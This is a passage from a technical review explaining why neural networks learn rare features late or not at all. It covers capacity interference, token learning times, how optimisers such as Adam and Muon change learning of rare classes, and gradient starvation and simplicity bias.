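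Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extended the quantization model to training data from several domains, such as code and mathematics. They assume that the domains share their most common skills, while each domain's rare skills are separate and take capacity from one another. This leaves out rare skills that several domains share, such as the ten rare tasks above. The omission may not matter much for predicting average errors, because their predictions on artificial data stayed accurate when up to 40 per cent of the rare skills overlapped.

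### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

Utility describes the best solution for a given width. It does not explain how gradient descent finds a rare feature when hundreds of steps may pass between one example of it and the next. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that has one unit and two equally strong tasks at right angles. Let θ be the angle between the unit's direction and the common task's feature. The common task's error is sin²θ and the rare task's is cos²θ. With a learning rate η (λ now stands for strength), each example changes the angle by about

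$$\Delta\theta_{\text{common}} = -\eta\sin 2\theta, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{rare}} = +\eta\sin 2\theta$$

When θ is small, *G* common examples in a row multiply it by (1 − 2η)ᴳ. With a learning rate of 0.01, one rare example increases θ by 2 per cent, and the next 99 common examples reduce it to 14 per cent of that value, so the unit forgets the rare task almost completely before the next rare example.

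With two units, one can settle on each task. Once the common task's error is zero, it causes no further corrections, and the other unit can keep what it learned from the rare task. For larger mixtures, Huang and colleagues prove that the combined weight change from the common tasks cannot exceed

$$2\sqrt{u_1\,\delta}$$

where *u*₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and δ is the total utility of those that the network has not captured. Extra width lowers δ and so weakens the corrections.

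This bound does not fully explain the difference between narrow and wide networks, because the common tasks' corrections also cancel to zero in a narrow network that has reached the best solution for those tasks. The difference arises after a rare example pushes the network away from that solution. In a narrow network, the push displaces part of a common feature, the error on that feature returns, and the next common examples push the network back. Huang and colleagues show that the rare feature can hold its place only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature in the network. In the table, this requires four units. If the network has more units than the common tasks can use, nothing pushes it back.

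A further experiment separated the effect of forgetting from that of frequency. The researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented all the missing examples in a single batch, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. In narrow networks, the rare task's share of the representation rose with each such batch and fell back to almost nothing before the next one, whereas in wide networks it accumulated. Longer gaps did some harm at every width, but far more in narrow networks. The rare task's utility was the same for every gap, so utility alone cannot explain this result.

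### Two invented tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained five language models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, using the public OLMo training code. The models' nominal sizes ranged from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and their exact sizes from 7 million to 4.7 billion. The researchers mixed in two tasks that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain. They picked 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a label after each pair of these tokens shows whether the first has the smaller value. In the addition task, the label is the token whose value equals the sum of the pair's values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

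Each task has about 10,000 examples. The models trained on half and were tested on the other half to see whether they had learned the rule or only memorised the examples. The frequency ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly 1,000 examples per training batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned rarer versions of both tasks and gave correct answers for pairs they had not seen. The effect of size depended on frequency. When the comparison task appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes had about the same error on the task at a given error on ordinary text, though larger models reached that point with less data. When the task appeared once per batch, the smaller models departed from this shared relationship one after another, and their error on the task levelled off.

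The gap between examples also mattered here. The researchers either presented one comparison example in every batch or saved them up and presented 10, 20, 50 or 100 at once. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the model with a higher error, even though the total number of examples was the same.

To look for interference directly, Huang and colleagues calculated which weight changes in a group of neurons in the first layer, which had the largest effect on the comparison task, would best reduce the error on that task. They then measured how closely the actual weight changes pointed in that direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

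| Model | Whole batch, when it contained the task | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Varied widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the smallest of these models, ordinary text moved the task's neurons at random along the task direction. It moved them about as strongly as a batch full of task examples did in the largest model, where ordinary text had almost no effect along that direction. This fits the explanation, but some of the difference would appear whatever the models had learned, because two random directions are usually closer to a right angle in a larger network. The figures for the two larger models also overlap.

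The language-model experiments test frequency but not utility. Huang and colleagues found the complexity of a natural task too hard to define, so they did not vary it. They also did not study larger models or models trained on far more text than usual. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that language models normally learn, so extremely rare tasks could behave differently.

Results from models trained on natural text are consistent with this. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, tested saved versions of the OLMo-2 models on questions such as which of two countries is larger. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion model began to after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion.

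They also trained models of 163 million parameters, adding different amounts of comparison sentences to the training text. These models failed when the added sentences made up 0.01 per cent of the data and succeeded at 0.1 per cent. With enough examples, a small model learned something that a model 40 times its size did not learn from natural text. The comparison favours the small model because its added sentences had exactly the same wording as the test questions.

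### Other reasons why larger models may learn more

Huang and colleagues do not claim that their explanation is complete. A larger model can also represent more complicated functions and learn more from each example. The ability to represent more complicated functions cannot explain their results with artificial mixtures, because even the narrow networks could learn each task separately. If learning more from each example were the explanation, a small model would only need more data to catch up, and there is independent evidence against that.

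Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed short biographies of invented people into web text. When the biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. When their share rose above 30 per cent, it began to memorise them. The researchers explain this by assuming that a model's limited capacity goes wherever a little more of it reduces the error most, which is the same principle as utility. They then removed a random subset of the biographies but kept the total share the same, so each remaining one appeared more often. The models memorised more biographies in total, as this explanation predicts.

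A more fundamental disagreement is over whether a network of width *N* can hold only *N* features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the observation that language models represent far more features than they have dimensions. The models do this through superposition, which uses directions that are not quite at right angles. Superposition works well when few features are present at once, because overlapping directions then rarely interfere. In Huang and colleagues' mixtures, every input has a component along every feature, so superposition would not help.

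In the toy model of Liu, Liu and Gore, a network represents only the most frequent features when superposition is weak. When superposition is strong, it represents all of them, and the error comes from their overlap. The average squared overlap is inversely proportional to the width, so doubling the width halves this error. This holds for almost any distribution of feature frequencies, unless a few features dominate. In four families of language models, the part of the error that depends on size scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. On this account, a small model still represents rare features, but poorly. The most frequent features get the longest vectors and the least overlap.

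The match in exponents is not conclusive. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the supporting measurements concern the final weights, which turn a model's activity into tokens, and do not show what limits the rest of the network. The toy model also omits the layers that do the computing. Learning to compare two hidden values requires this computing as well as a good representation of each token, so superposition may explain much of the average error without explaining why small models fail at a rare task.

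Capacity also limits what a trained model can learn later. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models close to full capacity could not absorb new information without overwriting old information. Models with spare capacity forgot almost nothing if their further training included text they had generated themselves. This agrees with the idea that common tasks overwrite rare ones mainly when there is no room for both.

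Early training can also interfere with later training. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels and then on mostly correct ones. Large networks recovered fully, apparently because they used different units for the second task, but small networks never did. A small model might therefore fail to learn something it otherwise could have, because its units were already in use for earlier data.

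The results with language models are harder to interpret. Models of up to 1 billion parameters ended with a higher error on English if the first half of their training consisted of code, mathematics, German or Finnish than if they trained on English throughout. Replacing 30 per cent of the training steps with English text removed part of the difference. But the models trained on English throughout had also seen about twice as much English.

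## How rare tokens and classes are learned, and how the optimiser matters

Networks usually learn rare features late, even when they have the capacity to represent them. The delay depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Language models are usually trained with other optimisers, and some of these help them learn rare words and facts much faster.

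### When a language model learns a token

To find out when a model learns a token, Wang recorded the loss on every token of a fixed validation text at many points in training, then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's record:

$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \frac{\Delta}{1+e^{k(t-T)}}$$

Here Δ is the size of the drop in loss, *k* its steepness and *T* its midpoint, which is the token's learning time. A token has a separate learning time in each context, so the same word can be learned early in one sentence and late in another. When Wang repeated training from different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same point each time. The learning time therefore depends mainly on the token and its context, and much less on the random seed.

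The main run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. Instead of training time, one further set of runs varied the amount of data (50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model), and another varied model size (60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters).

On average, the models learned tokens earlier the more frequent they were in the training text, with only small fluctuations in the trend. They also learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages early and tokens in code last, and they learned a token later if predicting it well required more of the preceding text. Wang examined these factors one at a time. Rare tokens may also need longer contexts, so the frequency trend doesn't show how much of their delay comes from rarity itself.

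### How separate steps add up to a smooth curve

Suppose the loss on each of a million tokens drops suddenly, at different times but by the same amount. Half of the tokens drop by step 1,000, half of the remainder by step 2,000, half of those left by step 4,000, and so on. The part of the average loss that training can still remove then halves every time the number of steps doubles. It follows a smooth power law, although no single token's loss does, because each token changes the average by only a millionth of its own drop.

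Each token's loss takes some time to drop, but Wang found that the drops have similar shapes. How fast the average loss falls at a given moment therefore depends mostly on how many tokens have their learning times near that moment. Wang replaced every token's curve with one shared shape, leaving only the learning times to differ, and reproduced the rate closely. In four smaller runs with different texts and ways of splitting them into tokens, this reconstruction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation in the rate.

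An artificial task supports the explanation. Wang trained a network on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common. The network learned short expressions before long ones, and its average loss fell roughly linearly rather than as a power law.

Wang also used the learning times to change the training data. From step 2,000 on, a model trained on more of the texts whose tokens were due to be learned by step 3,800, and its validation loss fell 11 per cent faster. How often a text appears therefore matters most when the model is ready to learn from it.

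### Why plain gradient descent is slow on rare classes

A class is one of the answers a network can predict. For a language model, each token in the vocabulary is a class. Gradient descent uses the gradient of the average loss, and a class that makes up 1 per cent of the examples contributes only 1 per cent of the terms in that average.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the consequence with a deliberately simple model. Each class has one weight of its own, and its loss is half the squared distance of that weight from the correct value. If the class has frequency π and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηπ, so after *t* steps a starting distance of 1 has shrunk to

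$$(1-\eta\pi)^t$$

If a common class has a frequency of 0.99 and a rare one has a frequency of 0.01, a learning rate of 1 brings the common class within 0.01 of its target in a single step, while the rare class needs 459 steps. Raising the learning rate helps little, because above about 2.02 the common class overshoots its target by more with every step.

With only two classes, this hardly affects the average loss, because the rare class makes up 1 per cent of the data. In text, rare tokens together make up a much larger share. By Zipf's law, the *k*th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k*. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that followed this law exactly, the tokens outside the top thousand would make up about a third of the text. If we set the learning rate so that the most common token reaches its target in one step, each step covers 1/*k* of the *k*th token's remaining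 distance to its target, so the 10,000th would need about 6,900 steps to get halfway.

Kunstner and colleagues found this pattern when they trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles. They divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches, made little or no progress on the rarest groups. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, made progress on all ten.

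The researchers then reproduced the effect without language data. They took the ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping a barcode into the corner of existing images. Half of the data now belonged to classes a thousand times rarer than the original ten. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam reduced the loss on both halves. On ImageNet photographs, SGD and Adam performed about equally well when all classes were equally common, but SGD fell behind when the class frequencies followed Zipf's law.

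The delay in learning rare classes also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so their absence from many small batches is not the main cause. Giving the rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD, as we would expect if their small share of the gradient caused the delay.

But imbalance alone does not make rare classes slower to learn. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if the inputs of all examples are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent learns each example independently and so fits rare classes as quickly as common ones. It fits a common class faster when the examples in that class are similar enough that an update for one also improves the fit to the others, so the effects of frequency and coherence are hard to separate here too.

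### How sign descent and Adam weaken the dependence

Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the two-class example, the gradient is the class's frequency times the distance to the target. The frequency is always positive, so it doesn't affect the sign. With steps of 0.01, the weights for the common and rare classes both take 100 steps to cover a distance of 1. After that, the weights may jump back and forth around their targets unless the steps get smaller.

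Adam has a similar effect. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. If a class becomes a hundred times rarer, the average gradient and the square root both become a hundred times smaller, so the step stays the same.

With small batches, this cancellation is incomplete. Suppose a weight has a gradient *g* when a rare token is in the batch and zero otherwise, and the token is in a fraction *q* of batches. The average gradient is *qg*, and the square root of the average squared gradient is √*q* times *g*. Adam's average step depends on the ratio of the two, so it is proportional to √*q*. The weight for a token in one batch out of a hundred therefore moves a tenth as fast as that of a token in every batch. Under SGD, it would move a hundredth as fast. If a token is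 so rare that each appearance fades from Adam's running average before the next, each appearance causes about the same change, and the speed is proportional to *q*, as under SGD.

To find out which part of Adam helps, Kunstner and colleagues trained the last layer of a small language model with several update rules. Sign descent did about as well as Adam on rare tokens. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length, which leaves its direction unchanged, helped much less.

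They also proved a result for a linear classifier in which every example of a class is the same and each class has its own input unit. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on a class of frequency π falls as 1/(π*t*), so a class ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on π. The researchers call this setting oversimplified and say it favours sign descent, since each input unit is active for only one class. It also leaves out bias terms. With a bias, the loss on rare classes rises at first, as we would expect if the classifier begins by moving towards the overall class frequencies.

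How much sign descent helps depends on how token frequencies are distributed. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that predicts each token from the one before it. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the *k*-th most common token is proportional to 1/*k*, and the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. The number sign descent needs grows only with the square root of vocabulary size, so sign descent is about a hundred times faster at common vocabulary sizes. The formulas matched training on web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If frequencies fall off much faster than 1/*k*, a few common tokens account for most of the loss, and gradient descent scales better than sign descent.

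### How Muon equalises the strengths of an update

Adam rescales weights one at a time. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek used for its V4 model, rescales a whole weight matrix at once. It adds up recent gradients, with older ones counting less, and splits the sum into modes by singular value decomposition:

$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^T \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta\mathbf{W} = -\eta\,\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^T$$

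**S** contains the singular values, and leaving it out is equivalent to setting them all to 1. A pattern that is very weak in the gradient then changes the weights as much as the strongest one. Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, because computing the decomposition at every step would take too long. The usual implementation uses Adam for the first and last layers of a language model, which hold the weights for individual tokens.

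Without the running sum, the method is called spectral descent. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, derived its learning times for linear networks. In a two-layer network that starts near zero, both layers' strengths for a mode grow by η per step. Their product is (η*t*)² after *t* steps, so it reaches its target *s* after √*s*/η steps. For the four-item table of canary, salmon, oak and rose, a learning rate of 0.01 gives these times, in epochs:

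| Mode | *s* | Gradient descent | Spectral descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.65 | 298 | 163 |
| Animal–plant | 1.73 | 431 | 132 |
| Canary–salmon, oak–rose | 1 | 691 | 100 |

The totals are not directly comparable, since a learning rate of 0.01 means something different for each method, but the order in which the modes finish is reversed. Under spectral descent, all modes grow at the same speed, and the weakest finish first because they have the least growing to do.

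Spectral descent learns an item with *K* features of its own in *K*^¼/η steps regardless of how rare the item is, while gradient descent takes longer to learn rarer items.

Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a small network to identify organisms from their attributes, a task close to Rogers and McClelland's. With gradient descent, the network learned to separate plants from animals first, but with Muon it learned broad and fine categories at a more even pace, so progressive differentiation depends partly on the optimiser.

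### Rare facts, classes and tokens under Muon

The most direct test of how optimisers learn rare facts is in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They invented biographies for more than 200,000 people, and the number of times each person appeared followed a power law. A 160-million-parameter language model then had to answer questions about these people, such as where someone worked. All the optimisers did well on the people who appeared most often. On the rarest people, SGD struggled, Adam did better, and Muon learned considerably faster than Adam, with less variation between runs.

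The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that benefit. In a language model, attention layers move information between tokens. Their query and key weights determine where to look, and their value and output weights determine what to pass on. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately and are thought to store many facts. On ordinary web text, after 10,000 steps, the losses were:

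| Weights trained with Muon (Adam for the rest) | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key | 3.89 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| All attention and feed-forward weights | 3.57 |

The same weights accounted for most of the gain on rare people. This fits the idea that a matrix stores a fact as one mode, which links a pattern for the question to a pattern for the answer. More common facts have stronger modes in the gradient, and Muon removes this difference in strength.

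A proof in the same paper explains why Adam is less reliable. It uses sign descent as a simplified version of Adam and considers a single step large enough to make the best-learned fact almost certain. After that step, the worst-learned fact can still have a probability near zero under gradient descent, while under Muon it is almost as certain as the best. Under sign descent, the result depends on how the network encodes the facts. If each fact uses its own units, all are learned equally well, but if the codes overlap, some can lag far behind. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to many steps and found that under simplified Muon the loss falls at the same exponential rate for every fact. Both results assume that the patterns for different facts are at right angles, which requires at least as many dimensions as facts.

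Vasudeva and colleagues tested a wider range of data, and Muon did not always beat Adam:

| Rare part of the data | Result |
|---|---|
| Rare tokens in children's stories | Muon learned faster than Adam and SGD |
| Photographs from classes 20 times rarer than the others | Muon beat two simpler optimisers that also fix the size of each step, mainly early in training |
| Celebrities with an uncommon combination of gender and hair colour | Muon beat SGD and, with longer training, matched Adam |
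| Sentence pairs in which a negation word wrongly suggests a contradiction | Muon beat SGD, but Adam beat Muon |

In the linear model, spectral descent has lower error on rare classes early in training, but both methods eventually reach the same solution. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on when training stops. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss also balanced learning more than Muon did, but this weighting requires knowing which examples belong to those groups.

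### Whether faster learning of weak patterns also fits noise

A rare fact and a chance coincidence can both appear as weak modes in the gradient, and we can't tell them apart by their singular values. An optimiser that strengthens every weak mode could therefore speed up the learning of coincidences as well as rare facts.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found a related drawback in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, joined by a shared layer, and trained it on only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. Each kind of input coded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and every output had to follow the same rule. With SGD, the network also gave correct answers on the other 35 pairings, and its shared layer used about four patterns, as many as the rule needs. With spectral descent, it fitted the training pairings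 equally well but memorised them separately, using many more patterns in the shared layer and failing on most of the other 35.

The researchers saw the same in a small two-layer transformer. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, but after training with Muon it did so poorly. Neither task contains wrong labels, so these are failures to find a shared rule rather than cases of fitting noise.

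On the other side, small batches seem to restore some of the preference for strong patterns. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, explain this through what noise does to a sign. If a gradient *g* comes with random noise of standard deviation σ, the average of its sign is

$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.8\,\frac{g}{\sigma} \quad \text{when } g \text{ is much smaller than } \sigma$$

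where erf is the error function. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.01 both have a sign of 1. With noise of size 1, their signs average about 0.08 and 0.008, so the stronger gradient again has ten times the effect. In a two-layer linear network with this kind of noise, the learning time becomes proportional to 1/√*s*. Strong modes come first once more, though by a smaller margin than under gradient descent, and the margin grows with depth.

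In one of their experiments, a linear network of 20 layers had to recover a pattern with only five non-zero numbers. Sign descent on the full dataset overfitted, fitting the training examples with many small, wrong numbers. With small batches or added noise, it recovered the five correct ones. The evidence from larger networks is weaker. A vision model trained with Muon had fewer independent patterns in its weights when the batches were smaller, but in a language model of 162 million parameters, cutting the batch size to a quarter reduced the number of such patterns by less than 1 per cent. Small batches also don't always prevent memorisation. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches in the task with seven kinds of input, and spectral descent still memorised the pairings.

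The noise that protects against weak coincidences also reduces Muon's advantage on rare facts. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) compares how many facts a weight matrix can store after one optimiser step when the facts' frequencies follow a power law. With the whole distribution available, Muon stores far more facts than gradient descent. With random batches, it stores more than SGD only if the batches are large enough.

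Noise matters most late in training, when the remaining gradients are small. Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, calculates that Muon's step then becomes, on average, an ordinary gradient step, with extra randomness that keeps the loss from falling as low as it could. Xie suggests switching to SGD with momentum at that stage. In Li and colleagues' model, by contrast, Muon's loss approaches its minimum faster than gradient descent's, even though a fixed share of the answers is random. But they analyse the average over all possible examples, where no individual wrong answer can be memorised, so their result doesn't show whether Muon would memorise wrong answers in a finite dataset.

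The link between frequency and learning speed therefore depends partly on the optimiser. With the same data and network, Adam or Muon can learn a rare feature much earlier than gradient descent does. But the link does not disappear altogether, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model in which Wang measured learning times was trained with Adam and still learned rare tokens later than common ones.

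## Why easy features can keep other predictive features from being learned

In the networks that learned about canaries and oaks, each feature had its own output and therefore its own error. After a network learned "move", the errors on "fly" still drove learning. Many networks give only one answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and several input features may each be enough to determine it. These features share one error, so once the network can get the answer from one of them, little error is left to drive learning of the others, even if they are common and the network has the capacity to learn them.

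When several features predict the answer, a network usually learns one that is easy to compute. Researchers call that feature a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a pneumonia-recognition network that relied on the metal tokens particular hospitals include in their chest X-rays.

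### Three versions of simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn and rely on features that are easy to compute. Researchers have meant different things by "easy". Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) found that stochastic gradient descent learns simple functions before complex ones. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) found that networks learn slowly oscillating functions before quickly oscillating ones. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) and Belrose and colleagues (2024) described the bias as learning simple statistics of the data, such as averages, before statistics that involve many inputs at once. Language models fit this last description when they match overall word frequencies before they match longer sequences of words.

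The three senses of complexity often agree. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature, whether the sum of four inputs is odd, is complex in all three. It takes more computation than their easy feature, it oscillates quickly because it flips whenever any one input changes, and it shows up only in statistics that involve all four inputs at once.

Oscillation frequency is different from how often a pattern occurs. For example, a fabric's weave oscillates quickly whether it appears in one photograph or in all of them.

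Recent work has tried to explain why networks learn in order from simple to complex, and to find where this does harm. Zhang and colleagues traced the order to the way hidden units grow from small weights, and Marty and colleagues traced it to the length of a function's description. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in images where fine texture matters more than shape, such as fabrics, ground surfaces and microscope images of tissue. They split each image into components by oscillation frequency, removed some of the lowest-frequency ones, and trained networks from scratch on what remained.

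Removing the slow components from both the training and test images of textures raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent on ordinary test images and by up to 40 per cent on test images with added fog. Networks trained on the full images had based most of their decisions on a few of these components, which carry things like shading and camera effects. On CIFAR-10, whose everyday objects have clear shapes, the gain on ordinary test images was only 0.6 per cent. In the texture images, the networks not only learned the slow components first but also made too little use of finer, more predictive patterns while those components were present.

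### How a learned feature uses up the error

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and let the margin *m* be its score for the correct class minus its score for the other. With cross-entropy, the gradient for every weight contains the factor 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is the probability the network gives to the wrong class. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It is the same for all features of an example, whichever of them produced the margin.

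A two-layer linear network shows the consequence. Suppose every example contains an easy feature of strength 2 and a hard one of strength 1, both of which always point to the correct class. If each feature has its own path through the hidden layer and *a* is the product of the two weights on a path, then

$$\tau\frac{da_j}{dt} = \frac{2\,s_j\,a_j}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad m = \sum_j s_j\,a_j$$

Because both paths share the same error, the hard path's growth factor is always the square root of the easy path's. If both start at 0.001, then when the easy path has grown 2,500-fold, to 2.5, the hard path has grown only 50-fold, to 0.05. At that point the network assigns a probability of 99.4 per cent to the correct class, and the easy feature supplies 99 per cent of the margin.

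Without the easy feature, the network would reach the same confidence from the hard feature in only about twice the time. With the easy feature present, doubling the hard path from 0.05 to 0.1 takes about 500,000 times as long as all the training so far. The network is still learning the hard feature, but too slowly to matter in practice.

### Two examples and two features

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect in very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their weights. They treated each feature as a pattern over the training examples with an associated strength, as in a singular value decomposition. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are weakly coupled, meaning that they partly share the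 same examples.

Their smallest case has two examples, with these margins:

$$m_1 = 0.8\,z_1 - 0.6\,z_2, \qquad m_2 = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$$

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the network's responses to the two features. The first feature helps with both examples. The second helps with the second example but gets in the way on the first. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and the second feature's strength fixed at 2, the solution is:

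| Strength of first feature | Response to first | Response to second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 6.23 | 0.36 |

The response to the second feature falls by a third, although that feature has not changed. A stronger first feature can produce a large margin on both examples with small weights, which leaves less error on the second example for the second feature to correct.

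Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. The penalty limits how confident the network becomes from a feature it already uses, so some error remains to drive learning of the others. In the two-example case, the response to the second feature no longer depends on the strength of the first.

They tested the remedy, spectral decoupling, on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but in only 10 per cent of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7 per cent test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4 per cent, not far below the 73.0 per cent of a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned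 colour, since its accuracy on images with colour but no digit was as bad as with ordinary training. But it was less confident about colour, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose its settings using the test conditions.

Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is just as reliable in new data, a network that ignores weaker features is less likely to learn coincidental patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large networks generalise well.

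### A rare feature that never appears without a common one

The term "gradient starvation" comes from an earlier paper that studied frequency directly, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018). It considers a class in which every example has one feature and only a share *f* also has a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either one is enough to identify the class. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, the paper proves that the odds the network gives the class from the rare feature alone are at most its odds from the common feature, raised to the power *f*.

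If training stops when the network assigns a probability of 99.99 per cent to its prediction from the common feature, the odds are 9,999 to 1. If the rare feature appears in a tenth of the examples, the odds from that feature alone are at most 9,999 to the power 0.1, or about 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 72 per cent.

| Share of the class with the rare feature | Highest confidence from it when training stops at 99% | When training stops at 99.99% |
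|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A feature in 1 per cent of the examples therefore leaves the network close to guessing, because the network gets few examples of it, and in those examples the common feature has already removed most of the error.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph in a dataset. A network trained on them classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2 per cent of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness, the most frequent feature, had kept the network from learning others, such as whiskers. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem for the effect of frequency, because brightness is also much easier to compute than whiskers.

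### Networks that use only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) held frequency constant and varied simplicity. Each artificial example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. The classes alternated across five bands along each of the other 49 numbers, so separating them took four thresholds. Every number identified the class perfectly on its own.

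Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling the values of some features between examples. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network did no better than chance. When they shuffled all 49 complex features, the network ranked the examples just as well and its scores hardly changed. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones perfectly, so neither the size of the network nor the amount of data had prevented the original network from learning them.

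The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when the vehicle was the only predictive feature.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. Each example had one simple feature, one feature with three bands, and many irrelevant inputs. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple feature were larger than those on the banded feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

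Relying on one feature can reduce accuracy even on data like the training data. In another experiment, the simple feature could identify the class in only 95 per cent of examples, while each of 49 others, with seven bands each, could identify it in all of them. The trained networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95 per cent test accuracy. They reached 98 to 99.9 per cent on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that would have classified them correctly.

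Standard defences, such as averaging several networks or training on inputs altered to cause mistakes, did little to help the networks learn the complex features. But the researchers constructed all these features themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

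### Predictivity against ease of extraction

Most real features are not perfectly reliable, and some are easier to extract than others, so networks have to trade reliability against ease of extraction. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this trade-off with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a single layer of weights can extract, and the other half carried a hard feature, which requires comparing inputs in a way that no single layer can. The hard feature matched the label in 90 per cent of the examples. They varied how often the easy feature matched the label from 50 to 100 per cent and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples.

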